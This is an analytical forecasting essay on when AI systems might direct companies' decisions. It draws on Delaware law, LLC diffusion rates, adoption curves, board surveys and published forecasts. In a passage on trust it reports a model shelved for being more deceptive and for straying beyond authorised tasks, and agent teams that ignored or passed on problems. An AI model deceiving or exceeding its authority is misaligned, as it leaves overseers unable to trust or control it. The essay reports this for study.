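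A different reference class gives a much higher estimate. Delaware amends its company law almost every year, usually with little opposition, because the state's income depends on keeping that law attractive. Even a controversial bill can pass quickly. In 2025, Senate Bill 21, which changed the rules for deals with controlling shareholders, passed by votes of 20–0 and 32–7 and was signed by the governor 36 days after it was introduced. A forecaster might start from 90% for bills like these, or odds of 9 to 1, and divide the odds by six because AI managers are new and much more controversial. The result is odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

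Both calculations use invented adjustments, but they show how much the choice of class matters. If the chance that someone introduces the bill in 2027 is 85%, the overall chance that it passes by the end of the session in June 2028 is between 26% and 51%. A forecaster could narrow that range by asking legislators how they intend to vote, which would probably be more useful than refining the base rate.

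### How an earlier form of company spread

If Delaware passes its bill, the next question is whether other states will follow, and the spread of the LLC is a natural first comparison. The LLC began with one oil company, Hamilton Brothers, which wanted limited liability without corporate income tax. Alaska's legislature turned the idea down, but Wyoming passed an LLC law in 1977. Florida followed in 1982, and no other state did for the next eight years.

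Uncertainty about tax held back the spread of LLCs. In 1988 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ruled that it would tax a Wyoming LLC as a partnership, the treatment Hamilton Brothers had wanted. By 1996 all 50 states had passed LLC laws.

A forecaster can estimate hazard rates from this history by dividing the number of new laws in a period by the number of state-years without a law. From 1978 through 1988, for example, 49 states had no law in five of the years and 48 had none in the other six, which makes 533 state-years, and only Florida passed one. The last column shows the chance that at least one of 49 states would pass a law in a given year at each period's rate, if states decided independently.

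| Period | States without a law at the start | New laws | Yearly rate per state | Chance that at least one of 49 acts in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1988 | 49 | 1 | 0.2% | 9% |
| 1989–1990 | 48 | 2 | 2% | 64% |
| 1991 | 46 | 4 | 9% | 99% |
| 1992 | 42 | 10 | 24% | Over 99% |
| 1993–1996 | 32 | 32 | All within four years | |

A single average rate would describe this history badly. Someone forecasting in 1987 would have seen two laws in ten years and concluded that the LLC was a curiosity. The IRS ruling and the rush of laws that followed raised the rate more than a hundredfold.

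For AICs, a forecaster should therefore estimate separately when something will remove the main uncertainty and how quickly states will act afterwards. A court decision upholding the liability shield, an insurer's willingness to cover AICs, or a good final report from Delaware's trial might remove that uncertainty, as the IRS ruling did. Until then, the slow rate from 1978 to 1988 is probably the better guide, and such an event may never come.

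### How far the comparison holds

In both cases, a state offers a new form of company that appeals mainly because it protects its owners, and other states have a reason to copy it to avoid losing fees. The AIC might spread faster at first, because legislators now have decades of experience with inventing business forms.

But the LLC is in the reference class because it succeeded. A fair class would also include failures such as the limited partnership association, a similar form that Pennsylvania created in 1874 and only a handful of states ever copied. The LLC also faced more indifference than hostility, while AICs already have opponents in Congress. Some states have moved to restrict AI's legal status before any state has allowed an AI agent to manage a company.

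Businesses governed by blockchain software, which runs on a shared digital ledger, are a closer match in subject. Quinn notes that several states have recognised them. Vermont did so in 2018, Wyoming in 2021, Tennessee in 2022 and Utah in 2023. Three more states in five years is a rate of about 1.2% per state per year, which gives a 46% chance that at least one of 49 states would act in a given year. That is between the figures for the LLC's slow and fast periods. However, four laws are not much to base an estimate on, and the estimate would be higher if the count missed any states.

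The spread of AICs between states may matter less than the spread of LLCs did. A company can register in Delaware and do business across the country, and most of the largest are already registered there. One permissive state could be enough for an AI system to gain formal authority over a first company. For thousands of companies to follow, other states' courts, banks and regulators would also have to accept a Delaware AIC as a valid business, and they could refuse long after Delaware had allowed AICs. De facto direction needs no new law, and in the earlier two-world example, removing the legal step entirely raised the total probability by only 3.5 points.

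## How long would firms take to hand over decisions once AI can make them?

Many boards would probably wait to hand over decisions, even if the law allowed it and AI systems could run large companies well. Electricity, computers and most other business technologies took years or decades to spread after they first worked. Forecasters estimate this delay, called the adoption lag, from how earlier technologies spread and from what firms would gain or lose by handing over decisions now.

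### The S-shaped curve

Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The simplest formula for this S-shape is the logistic curve:

F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k* × (t − *m*)))

F(t) is the share of eventual adopters that have adopted by year t, *m* is the year in which the share reaches half, and *k* sets the speed of adoption. The share takes 4.4 / *k* years to rise from 10% to 90%.

The curve has this shape because firms copy one another. Adoption is slow at first because there are few adopters to copy, and it slows again near the end because few firms are left to persuade. The chance that a remaining firm adopts in a given year (its hazard rate) is therefore *k* × F(t), which rises as the technology spreads. In a 1961 study of twelve industrial innovations, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that firms copied each other faster when an innovation was more profitable and needed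 a smaller investment.

Factory electrification is a useful reference class because the figures cover its whole spread. American factories began using electric motors in about 1884. Motors supplied roughly 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899, just over half by about 1920 and 78% in 1929. A logistic curve through the 1899 and 1929 figures has a *k* of 0.14 and reaches half in 1920. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% takes 31 years.

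Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, explain why electrification took so long. Many factories first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and changed nothing else. The larger gains came when factories gave machines their own smaller motors and rearranged the floor, which was expensive. Johnston and colleagues think AI agents could spread faster because a firm can try a new way of working without rebuilding a plant. Electrification also left the factory owner in charge, so it doesn't show how long people take to give up their own power.

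### Separate dates for the first firm and the typical firm

In a group of 1,000 large firms, the first adopter brings the share of adopters to 0.1%. On a logistic curve with growth rate *k*, it takes another 6.9 / *k* years for the share to reach half. That would be 49 years with electrification's *k* of 0.14, or seven years with a *k* of 1.

The actual gap for electrification was about 36 years, so the curve fitted the middle of the process well but missed its beginning by 13 years. This is a common problem, because the first adopter is unusual by definition. A founder who controls the votes and likes risk could hand over a company's decisions to AI years before a curve would predict. Forecasters should therefore estimate the dates for the first firm and the typical firm separately, and use the curve only for the typical firm.

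### What a firm gains and loses by handing over

Suppose AI direction would raise a company's profit by $12 million a year through faster and better decisions. It would also bring a 2% chance each year of an error costing $200 million, which averages $4 million a year. Insurance, audits and legal advice would cost another $2 million a year, leaving a net gain of $6 million a year. If the company's owners discount future money at 10% a year, that gain would be worth $60 million today. Reorganising the company would cost $20 million, so handing over decisions would be worth $40 million.

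The board might still be right to wait. If better software and other firms' experience will cut the cost of reorganising to $12 million next year, waiting is worth ($60 million − $12 million) / 1.1, or $43.6 million. Handing over now would be profitable, but less so than waiting a year. If waiting also loses the company customers worth $5 million today, its value falls to $38.6 million and handing over now becomes the better choice.

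Loss of control is the hardest cost to estimate. A company that has dismissed its senior managers can't easily replace them if the AI system starts to fail or its supplier withdraws it. If the company has a 5% chance each year of having to return to human managers, at a cost of $100 million, its average gain falls from $6 million a year to about $1 million. A gain of that size each year is worth around $10 million today, which is less than the cost of reorganising.

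Shareholders also receive most of the gain from handing decisions to AI, while directors can lose their jobs and face lawsuits. *Global Directors’ and Officers’ Survey Report 2026* (Ruiz, 2026) lists errors, litigation and a lack of insurance readiness among boards' growing AI risks. Directors could also get into trouble for ignoring AI. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) argues that AI may raise the standard of diligence expected of boards. But directors can meet a higher standard by using AI to check decisions, without letting it make them.

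### Will some decisions always need a manager?

Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models how AI changes the span of control, the number of people one manager can supervise. Each subordinate takes up a fraction *c* of the manager's time:

*c* = *f* + (*c₀* − *f*) / (1 + γ*K*)

Here *c₀* is the fraction before AI, *K* is the amount of AI the firm has, and γ is how effectively AI cuts routine coordination. The floor, *f*, is the time that consequential decisions still take when nobody can easily test the alternatives first. The largest possible span is 1 / *c*. The table uses one of Farach's illustrative cases, in which *c₀* is 0.3.

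| AI's effect on routine coordination (γ*K*) | Span if the floor is 0.06 | Span if there is no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 16.7 |
| 9 | 11.9 | 33.3 |
| 99 | 16.0 | 333 |

Managers' spans of control grow indefinitely without a floor, but with one they widen only until they level off just below 17. With the floor, a firm with 1,000 workers would go from six layers of management to three by Farach's formula, but it would always need some human managers.

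This matters for AI direction because a firm can become much flatter while people still make all its major decisions. AI direction requires the floor to fall to zero for those decisions, either because AI systems can make them or because managers stop giving them any attention. The chief executive who signs everything has in effect reduced it to zero, wisely or not.

The evidence so far doesn't show which column is right. Farach cites research by Ewens and Giroud, who found that US public firms had fewer layers of management after adopting AI, but both columns predict that at first. A rival model by Xu and colleagues predicts that spans will shrink before they grow. A benchmark by Pan and colleagues gives some support for a floor. It tested AI models at points where a software or research project could go in different directions. The models chose correctly 62.3% of the time when the deciding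 evidence was already available, but only 21.0% when it would take substantial further work to emerge. But they might do better with training, and Farach notes there are no comparable human scores.

Researchers could test for a floor by choosing in advance which decisions count as consequential, then recording how long managers spend on them per subordinate before and after a firm automates routine work. If that time settles well above zero, there is probably a floor. Researchers would also need to track how the decisions turned out, because managers might spend less time on them only because they check less carefully.

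### What boards use AI for now

Directors have taken up AI quickly. Morrison (2026), in *AI*, reports that 82% of 104 surveyed directors of US public companies had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months, up from 66% in September 2025. They mostly used it to learn about technical topics, prepare for discussions, compare their company with others and summarise papers.

Companies seem to know little about their directors' use of AI. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) surveyed mainly company secretaries and in-house lawyers, and 71% of those at public companies were unsure whether their boards had used AI in meeting-related work. Only 7% knew of boards using it for strategy. Of the public companies, 47% did not expressly support its use in board work, and only 8% had told directors to check its output. The two surveys covered different companies, but the contrast suggests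 that many directors use AI on their own initiative. If so, a forecaster who relies on board policies and minutes will underestimate how much AI influences decisions.

Board Intelligence, which sells software to boards, surveyed 405 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs. It found that 84% of boards had discussed which decisions humans should lead and which AI should lead (Pantelides, 2026, *Board decision-making under pressure as AI forces leaders into higher-stakes choices*). Birchall adds that 49% of directors said their boards were reviewing which decisions should stay with humans. Yet 40% of respondents expected little or no change in how boards work over the next five years.

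Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ told Birchall that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a deadlock. This is closer to making a decision than summarising papers is, though people still chose to ask the AI and accept its answer. Directors generally seem wary of relying on AI too much. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, 35% of US directors named overreliance on AI output among their main concerns, and 71% said their boards needed stronger AI skills.

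None of these figures measures the origination share or the override rate, so they can't show how many boards have begun to approve AI proposals out of habit.

### Why AI developers may not be typical

The fastest measured handover is inside an AI developer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26% of AI research and development there in August 2026. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

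For the estimate, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it was automated. Claude might overestimate or underestimate how much Anthropic relies on it, and outsiders can't easily check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR did conclude that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

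A logistic curve through 1% in February and 26% in August would reach 50% in October 2026 and 90% in February 2027. But two points aren't enough to tell where a curve will level off, and the last tasks to change may be the decisions that matter most. Directing a company mainly involves deciding what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions, found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

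Other firms are also unlikely to move as fast as OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work there, call the company an unusually favourable place for AI agents. Its staff know the models well, can use them without limits, receive training and share what they learn. Much of their work is software, which AI systems can check themselves.

Data on Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, show that its use differs widely between OpenAI and other organisations. In June 2026, almost all active OpenAI workers used Codex each week. Among people using OpenAI's products through other organisations, only 17.3% had used it in the previous 28 days. Nearly 29% of Codex users at OpenAI had at least five agents running at once at some point in a week, while 67% of users in other organisations never ran two at once. All these people could use much the same technology, so most of the difference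 must come from their circumstances.

Developers' own use of AI tools may still give an early indication of how other firms will use them. Johnston and colleagues found that other organisations' use in June 2026 resembled OpenAI's own in the second half of 2025, a lag of roughly six to twelve months. Change can also be abrupt once it starts. In OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams, Codex's share of AI output rose from about 20% to 75% within a month. Those employees kept their authority when they changed tools, though, whereas a board that hands over strategy gives up much of its own.

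### How long does trust take?

A board may believe that an AI system is competent and still not trust it to stay within its authority. OpenAI had that problem with its own GPT-6.1 Astra and abandoned the model's planned October release (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

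OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so even a company that had built its management around the expected model would have lost only a month or two because of the failure. But the episode shows that a newer model can be less trustworthy than an older one, which gives boards a reason to test each new release before relying on it.

Companies that use many agents have a further problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that agents working in teams on software and consulting tasks checked less than single agents did and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but letting the agents criticise one another did not reliably help. If such simple changes also work in real companies, this problem need not delay adoption for long.

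Proving that an AI system rarely makes disastrous decisions could take much longer. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its major decisions are disastrous, a board would need to see 299 in a row without a disaster. A company that makes 40 major decisions a year would need seven and a half years. If 100 similar companies used the same model and trusted each other's reports, they could pool their records and reach 299 decisions in less than a month, although they would still have to wait to see how those decisions turned out.

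### Institutions or competition?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Their view implies that firms would take a long time to hand over decisions even after AI could make them, because boards, insurers, courts and lenders would each have to change how they work, and because strategy is highly open-ended.

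The opposing argument is that competition will force firms to move quickly, because if a few gain from AI direction, their rivals will have to copy them or lose customers and investors. Some of this pressure already exists. BCG, a consulting firm, surveyed 351 chief executives and 274 board members, and 61% of the chief executives said their boards were rushing AI transformation. BCG named fear of missing out as one of the causes.

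Competition works slowly if it has to drive slow adopters out of business. Suppose a firm directed by AI grows 5% a year while an otherwise identical rival stays the same size. After four years the AI-directed firm would be only 22% larger, and it would take 14 years to become twice as large. If it grew 20% a year, it would double in less than four years. So competition could force most firms to hand over decisions by 2030 only if the gains were very large or firms copied each other before the results were clear. Fear of missing out could lead firms to copy each other that early, but the boards in BCG's survey were hurrying to change their companies, not to give up their own powers.

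The institutional view applies better to firms that formally reorganise than to firms whose executives gradually stop questioning an AI system's proposals, because no institution has to approve that gradual change.

The two views imply quite different predictions for the end of 2030.

| | If institutions set the pace | If competition forces delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI by directors and executives | Nearly universal, for advice | Nearly universal, and many approve its proposals unchanged |
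| Pricing, stock and advertising decisions | Often delegated within limits | Delegated in most firms |
| Large firms under AI direction | None, or a few unusual cases | Perhaps one in ten, mainly in software and online business |

The last row corresponds to two invented curves. With *m* at 2050 and *k* at 0.3, about 0.25% of eventual adopters would be under AI direction by the end of 2030, or two or three firms in 1,000. With *m* at 2032 and *k* at 1, the share would be 12%, or about 120 firms in 1,000. Changing only the slower curve's *k* from 0.3 to 0.5 would lower its figure to 0.05 firms in 1,000, effectively none. Someone who agrees entirely with Kapoor and colleagues about the typical firm could therefore still expect the first large company to come under AI direction before 2030, or decades later.

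## What dates do experts and forecasting platforms give?

Published forecasts differ about as much as the two invented curves did. Most are about what AI will be able to do rather than when it will direct companies' decisions, so anyone using them has to add the time that owners, boards and legislators would take to respond.

### The most direct forecast

The closest match is will_aldred's Metaculus question about when an AI chief executive will first openly run a company. In November 2025, the median forecast was August 2050 for a company worth over $1 billion and June 2065 for one worth over $1 trillion.

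Only 18 people had made a forecast. If they were a random sample of well-informed people, the 95% confidence interval for the median would run from their fifth-earliest date to their fifth-latest. For example, if their dates were spaced four years apart from 2030 to 2098, the median would be 2064 and the interval would be 2046 to 2082. Even that interval would be too narrow, because the forecasters chose the question themselves. The question had also attracted only three comments, so there was little reasoning to check.

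Some of the forecasts were probably out of date as well. By December 2024, 17 people had answered will_aldred's question, and they gave a combined 10.7% chance that the event would happen before January 1, 2025. A few may have thought that Tang Yu already qualified, but more likely they had made their forecasts months earlier and never returned to them. Removing that 10.7% and scaling up the rest would move the median from 2054 to about 2061, assuming probability is spread evenly between 2054 and 2087. The forecasters also gave a 19.6% chance that the event would happen after 2100 or never. These figures do not specify a company size, so comparing them with the 2050 median would not show whether opinion changed during 2025.

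A related question had more forecasters. In September 2025, 60 people on Metaculus gave a 6% chance that a company with a single employee would be worth $1 billion before 2030 (*Will a company with 1 employee achieve a $1 billion valuation*, 2025). An AI system would not necessarily direct such a company, since the one employee could be a founder who makes every major decision. An AI system could also direct a company with thousands of employees.

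### What does the economists' 14% mean?

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger survey for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* between October 2025 and February 2026. It described three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. Participants gave the probability that each scenario would be a future expert panel's most common choice as the best match for the world at that time.

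| Group | People | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 52 | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 401 | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

These are averages. The median economist gave the rapid scenario only 10%.

Participants took eight hours on average, far longer than most surveys require, but only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted finished. Karger and colleagues kept 121 of them after checking that they met the criteria. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group recruited for being well known.

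Only the rapid scenario mentions chief executives. One AI agent writes a prize-worthy novel, turns it into a film, negotiates the contracts and launches the marketing, while related agents run the publisher and the film studio "at the level of highly competent CEOs". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, shortens this to AI that can run businesses at the level of a competent CEO. A reader of the summary could easily conclude that economists see a 14% chance of AI chief executives by 2030.

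The forecasters were considering scenarios that describe what AI could do, not when it would direct companies' decisions. Their instructions warned that regulation, social norms or the work of integrating AI could delay its use. Even in the rapid scenario, people keep a role in leadership, "mostly for setting high-level vision". If people do set that vision, the AI systems have delegated powers and do not direct the company. In the moderate scenario, people still run the boardrooms, and executives hand multi-day projects to software.

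The 14% could also be too low as an estimate of the chance that AI systems will be competent to direct companies. The rapid scenario includes robots that can find their way around any home in the world and fix the plumbing while doing the dishes. If AI systems could manage companies very well but robots were still clumsy, the panel might choose the moderate scenario.

An example with invented figures shows how far apart these probabilities can be. Suppose AI could run a company as well as a competent chief executive in 90% of the futures that the panel would call rapid, 25% of the moderate ones and 2% of the slow ones. Using the economists' averages, the chance that AI has this ability by the end of 2030 would be:

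0.14 × 90% + 0.474 × 25% + 0.386 × 2% = 25%

If there were a 25% chance that AI had that ability and, given that ability, a 5% chance that AI would direct a company worth over $1 billion by then, the overall chance of AI direction would be about 1%. The same 14% would be consistent with these figures.

### Why did AI researchers give dates 69 years apart?

In a 2023 survey led by Katja Grace, 2,778 AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues explain that the second event requires economic deployment as well as ability. If so, most of the 69-year gap would be an adoption lag.

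The survey's wording doesn't support that reading. The instructions for both questions were to consider what would be feasible and ignore adoption. The main difference was that one was about tasks and the other about occupations. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation, so consistent answers would have been close together.

This means we can't safely assume that adoption explains any of the gap. Some researchers may have thought about adoption despite the instructions, and others may have pictured a particular job, such as a surgeon's, that seemed harder to automate than a list of tasks. Sarma and colleagues note that wording can shift answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, and here the definition changed too.

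The gap is also unstable. A year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164, 104 years apart, so the gap shrank by 35 years in a single year. A real adoption lag is unlikely to have changed that much so quickly.

Researchers could measure how long experts expect adoption to take by randomly dividing them into two groups. One group would estimate when AI systems could direct a large company as well as people do, and the other would estimate when AI systems would actually be directing one. Because the questions would otherwise be identical, the difference between the groups' answers would mostly reflect the expected delay in adoption.

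### The forecasts compared

The table also includes three forecasts of narrower or vaguer events. The first is the question in McCaslin and colleagues' conditional trees, which combined AI executives with research productivity. The second, from Metaculus' *When will an AI program be better than humans* (2021), is about AI systems outperforming people at forecasting. The third, also from Metaculus, is about "weakly general" AI, meaning a single system that passes a fixed set of tests, none of which involves running a business.

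| Event | When people made the forecast | Who | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company worth over $1 billion openly run by an AI chief executive | November 2025 | 18 Metaculus forecasters | Median August 2050 |
| The same, for a company worth over $1 trillion | November 2025 | 18 Metaculus forecasters | Median June 2065 |
| Company with one employee worth $1 billion before 2030 | September 2025 | 60 Metaculus forecasters | 6% |
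| By 2050, AI performs entire executive roles at top companies, or research productivity exceeds its 1930 level | By 2024 | Superforecasters; four experts | 21%; 46% |
| Rapid scenario is a panel's most common choice for 2030 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Economists; AI experts; superforecasters; public | 14%; 16%; 13%; 18% |
| Machines outperform humans at every task | 2023 | AI researchers | Median 2047 |
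| Full automation of labour | 2023 | AI researchers | Median 2116 |
| AI better than humans at Metaculus forecasts | December 2024 | 166 Metaculus forecasters | Median August 2030 |
| First weakly general AI | June 2026 | About 1,700 Metaculus forecasters | Median June 2028 |

The Metaculus forecast with the most participants, 1,700 people, is for one of the events furthest from AI directing a company's decisions. Even a reader who trusts it would learn little from it about when a board would hand its major decisions to AI.

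### What forecasters disagree about

The groups in Karger and colleagues' survey largely agree about how capable AI will become, with average probabilities for the rapid scenario that differ by less than six percentage points. People within each group disagree more. For example, a quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more.

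Other evidence on AI's abilities points to earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues reported in early 2026 that forecasts from expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved earlier over the previous five years. Some leaders of AI companies expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people, within one to four years. These leaders know their own systems well, but they benefit when investors believe their forecasts.

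Forecasts of adoption differ even when forecasters assume the same level of AI ability. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected generative AI to assist with 62% of American work hours in 2050, while the median superforecaster expected 33%. For 2030, the median economist expected 24.2%, even though AI in that scenario could by then manage companies like a highly competent chief executive. When economists assumed no particular scenario, their median forecast for 2030 was 10.1%. If economists expect AI to assist with so little work by then, they probably expect it to direct very few large companies.

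Their reasons resemble the institutional view. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some economists pointed out that electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others thought shortages of energy and chips, or the time needed to build data centres, would slow the economic gains. Those shortages matter much less for the first AI-directed company, which would need only a tiny share of the world's chips.

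Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree more about the economic effects of highly capable AI than about how soon it will arrive. A rough calculation using the economists' forecasts for growth in 2030 shows how this can happen. Suppose two economists both expect annual growth of 3.3% in the rapid scenario and about 2.4% otherwise, but one gives that scenario a 6.7% chance and the other a 20% chance. Their overall growth forecasts differ by only 0.12 percentage points. Now suppose both give it a 14% chance, but one expects growth of 2.9% in that scenario and the other 4.5%, the lower and upper quartiles of the economists' answers. Their overall forecasts then differ by 0.22 points, nearly twice as much.

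An earlier analysis by Cunningham, which Karger and colleagues discuss, concluded instead that the disagreement is mainly about AI progress. The two conclusions may be partly compatible, because the "rapid" scenario covers everything from AI that just surpasses people to AI far beyond them. Two economists who expect different growth in that scenario may therefore be imagining AI systems of very different ability. The survey measured disagreement about the whole economy, and nobody has done the same analysis for AI direction of companies, where only a few boards and owners have to be persuaded.

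Some of the widest differences between dates come from definitions. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reported in July that an AI system would soon run a company, while the Metaculus median was still decades away. Both could be right, because the article is about Skyfall AI's plan to buy a business for up to $1 million, and the Metaculus question requires a company worth at least a thousand times as much.

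Michael Ioffe, chief executive of the software company Arist, expects AI agents to recommend major decisions soon, including layoffs, but he expects executives to keep the final say (Sataua, 2026, *AI could soon be telling CEOs whom to lay off*).

Some disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on definitions. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

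### Which forecasts predate the advances of 2026?

Only the table's forecast for weakly general AI comes entirely from 2026, and even that one dates from June. The researchers' medians of 2047 and 2116 are three years old.

The economists' survey closed in February 2026, before Claude took over much of Anthropic's research. Its moderate scenario for the end of 2030 required AI to handle almost all freelance software jobs that take a person up to five days. The large software projects Redwood Research described in March 2026 don't quite meet that standard, because freelance work includes jobs that are harder to check and the AI has to do them reliably. But they suggest that AI could meet the software part of the scenario well before 2030. Progress in software is weaker evidence about the scenario's robots.

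In November 2025, the Metaculus forecasters also could not have known about Delaware's draft bill or the experiments in which AI agents ran a shop and a café. This evidence is mixed, because the bill makes formal authority more likely but the shop and café both lost money.

Metaculus's 2050 median can't simply be updated for faster progress in AI, because the forecast doesn't separate the time AI needs to become competent from the time boards would then take to let it direct companies. A forecaster who expected competent AI in 2035 and another 15 years for boards would move the date to 2045 if the 2026 advances brought competence forward to 2030 and left the 15 years unchanged. A forecaster who expected competent AI by 2030 and another 20 years for boards would move the date forward by only about three years, even if AI were competent today.

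## How can the forecast be checked early, and when should it change?

Someone who gives AI direction a 33% chance by the end of 2035 may not learn the outcome for nine years, and one outcome would be weak evidence of whether the forecast was good. In the meantime, the forecaster can partly check the forecast in three ways: by scoring forecasts of earlier steps, trying the method on past technologies, and looking for contradictions between their own answers.

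### Scoring forecasts of earlier steps

The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a single yes-or-no question it is:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster gives an 85% chance that a legislator introduces Delaware's AIC bill in 2027, a 60% chance that Andon Market is still open at the end of that year, and a 20% chance that an insurer has publicly offered to cover an AI manager's decisions by then. If a legislator introduces the bill, the shop closes and no insurer makes the offer, the squared errors are 0.0225, 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.14. The forecaster was wrong about the shop but still did better than someone who answered 50% every time, which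 would average 0.25.

Exaggerating doesn't improve a forecaster's expected score. If someone forecasts a probability *p* for an event whose real chance is *q*, their expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q* × (1 − *q*), which is lowest, and so best, when *p* equals *q*. Someone who correctly believes the chance is 70% but states 95% to sound decisive adds 0.0625 to their expected score.

Three questions are far too few to judge a forecaster. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives every event a 70% chance and a rival always says 50%. The first leads by an average of 0.04 per question, but the lead varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.183. It would take about (2 × 0.183 / 0.04)² = 84 independent questions for the average lead to reach twice its standard error. Questions about AI are not independent, because one surprise in AI progress can settle many of them at once, so even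 more would be needed. Forecasters should also get a separate score for each prerequisite, since someone who is excellent at predicting test results may know nothing about company boards.

An early test is most useful when people who disagree about the final date also expect different results from the test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* constructs such tests by working backwards from a predicted date. In March 2025, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI", which would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. The post, written in late 2025, argues that smooth progress towards that date would require AI to speed up research engineers about 1.8 times by March 2026, almost three times by June and five times by September. It gives Anthropic's prediction a 6% chance of coming true.

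Even a clear miss would be fairly weak evidence against the forecast. If Anthropic meant a 50% chance, the probability of a miss was 50%, compared with 94% under a 6% forecast. A miss would therefore favour the lower figure by only 94 to 50, or about 1.9 to 1.

The same approach works for AI direction. For a company worth over $1 billion to complete twelve months of AI direction by the end of 2032, the handover has to happen by the end of 2031. If lenders first want a two-year record, a comparable AI-run business has to be operating by the end of 2029. If no such business is operating by then, the forecaster has to choose a later date or explain why lenders would no longer want the record.

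Some forecasts are scenarios without probabilities, so they can't be given a Brier score, but their pace can be compared with actual progress. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes very fast AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%.

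In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, those events would come 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they would come between August 2027 and December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65% by averaging over categories of prediction, but averaging over individual predictions gave 75% from the same data.

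### Trying the method on past technologies

A forecaster can also test the method on a technology whose history is known, estimating the steps using only what people knew in an earlier year. Repeating this for enough technologies would show whether the method tends to give dates that are too early or too late.

Hindsight is the main problem. Someone who knows that electrification took decades will easily think of obstacles that an engineer in 1890 might have missed. Choosing only technologies that eventually spread also makes lags look too short. Lists that other people made before the outcomes were known are safer, and one of them includes an AI system on a company board.

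### The World Economic Forum's 2015 survey

In March 2015, the World Economic Forum asked executives and experts in information technology when 21 "tipping points" would occur, and received 816 responses. According to its report *Deep Shift* (2015), 45.2% of respondents expected "The first AI machine on a corporate board of directors" by 2025, the lowest figure for any of the 21. Whether they were right depends on what counts as an AI machine being on a board.

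| What counts | Best candidate | Had it happened by the end of 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| A company announces that software is a member of its board | VITAL, May 2014 | Yes, ten months before the survey |
| An AI system votes on a large company's full agenda | SKAI, September 2025 | Yes, by the fund's account |
| The law recognises an AI system as a director | None | No |
| An AI system makes most of the board's major decisions | None known | No |

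Respondents could answer that a tipping point had already happened, and on the loosest reading that answer was correct. The wording was too vague for anyone to tell whether the forecast came true.

The 45.2% is also only the share of respondents who chose an answer of ten years or less, not a probability. However, the World Economic Forum's press release *Robots in the Boardroom and Other Technology Tipping Points* (2015) said that the survey "predicts dates", and that nearly half of respondents expected an AI machine on a board by 2025.

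Suppose each of the 816 people gave the date by which they thought the event was as likely as not. The share giving a date of 2025 or earlier would be 100% if they all put the chance by 2025 at 51%, and zero if they all put it at 49%. A share of 45.2% is therefore compatible with an average probability anywhere from about 23% (0.452 × 50%) to about 73% (0.452 × 100% + 0.548 × 50%).

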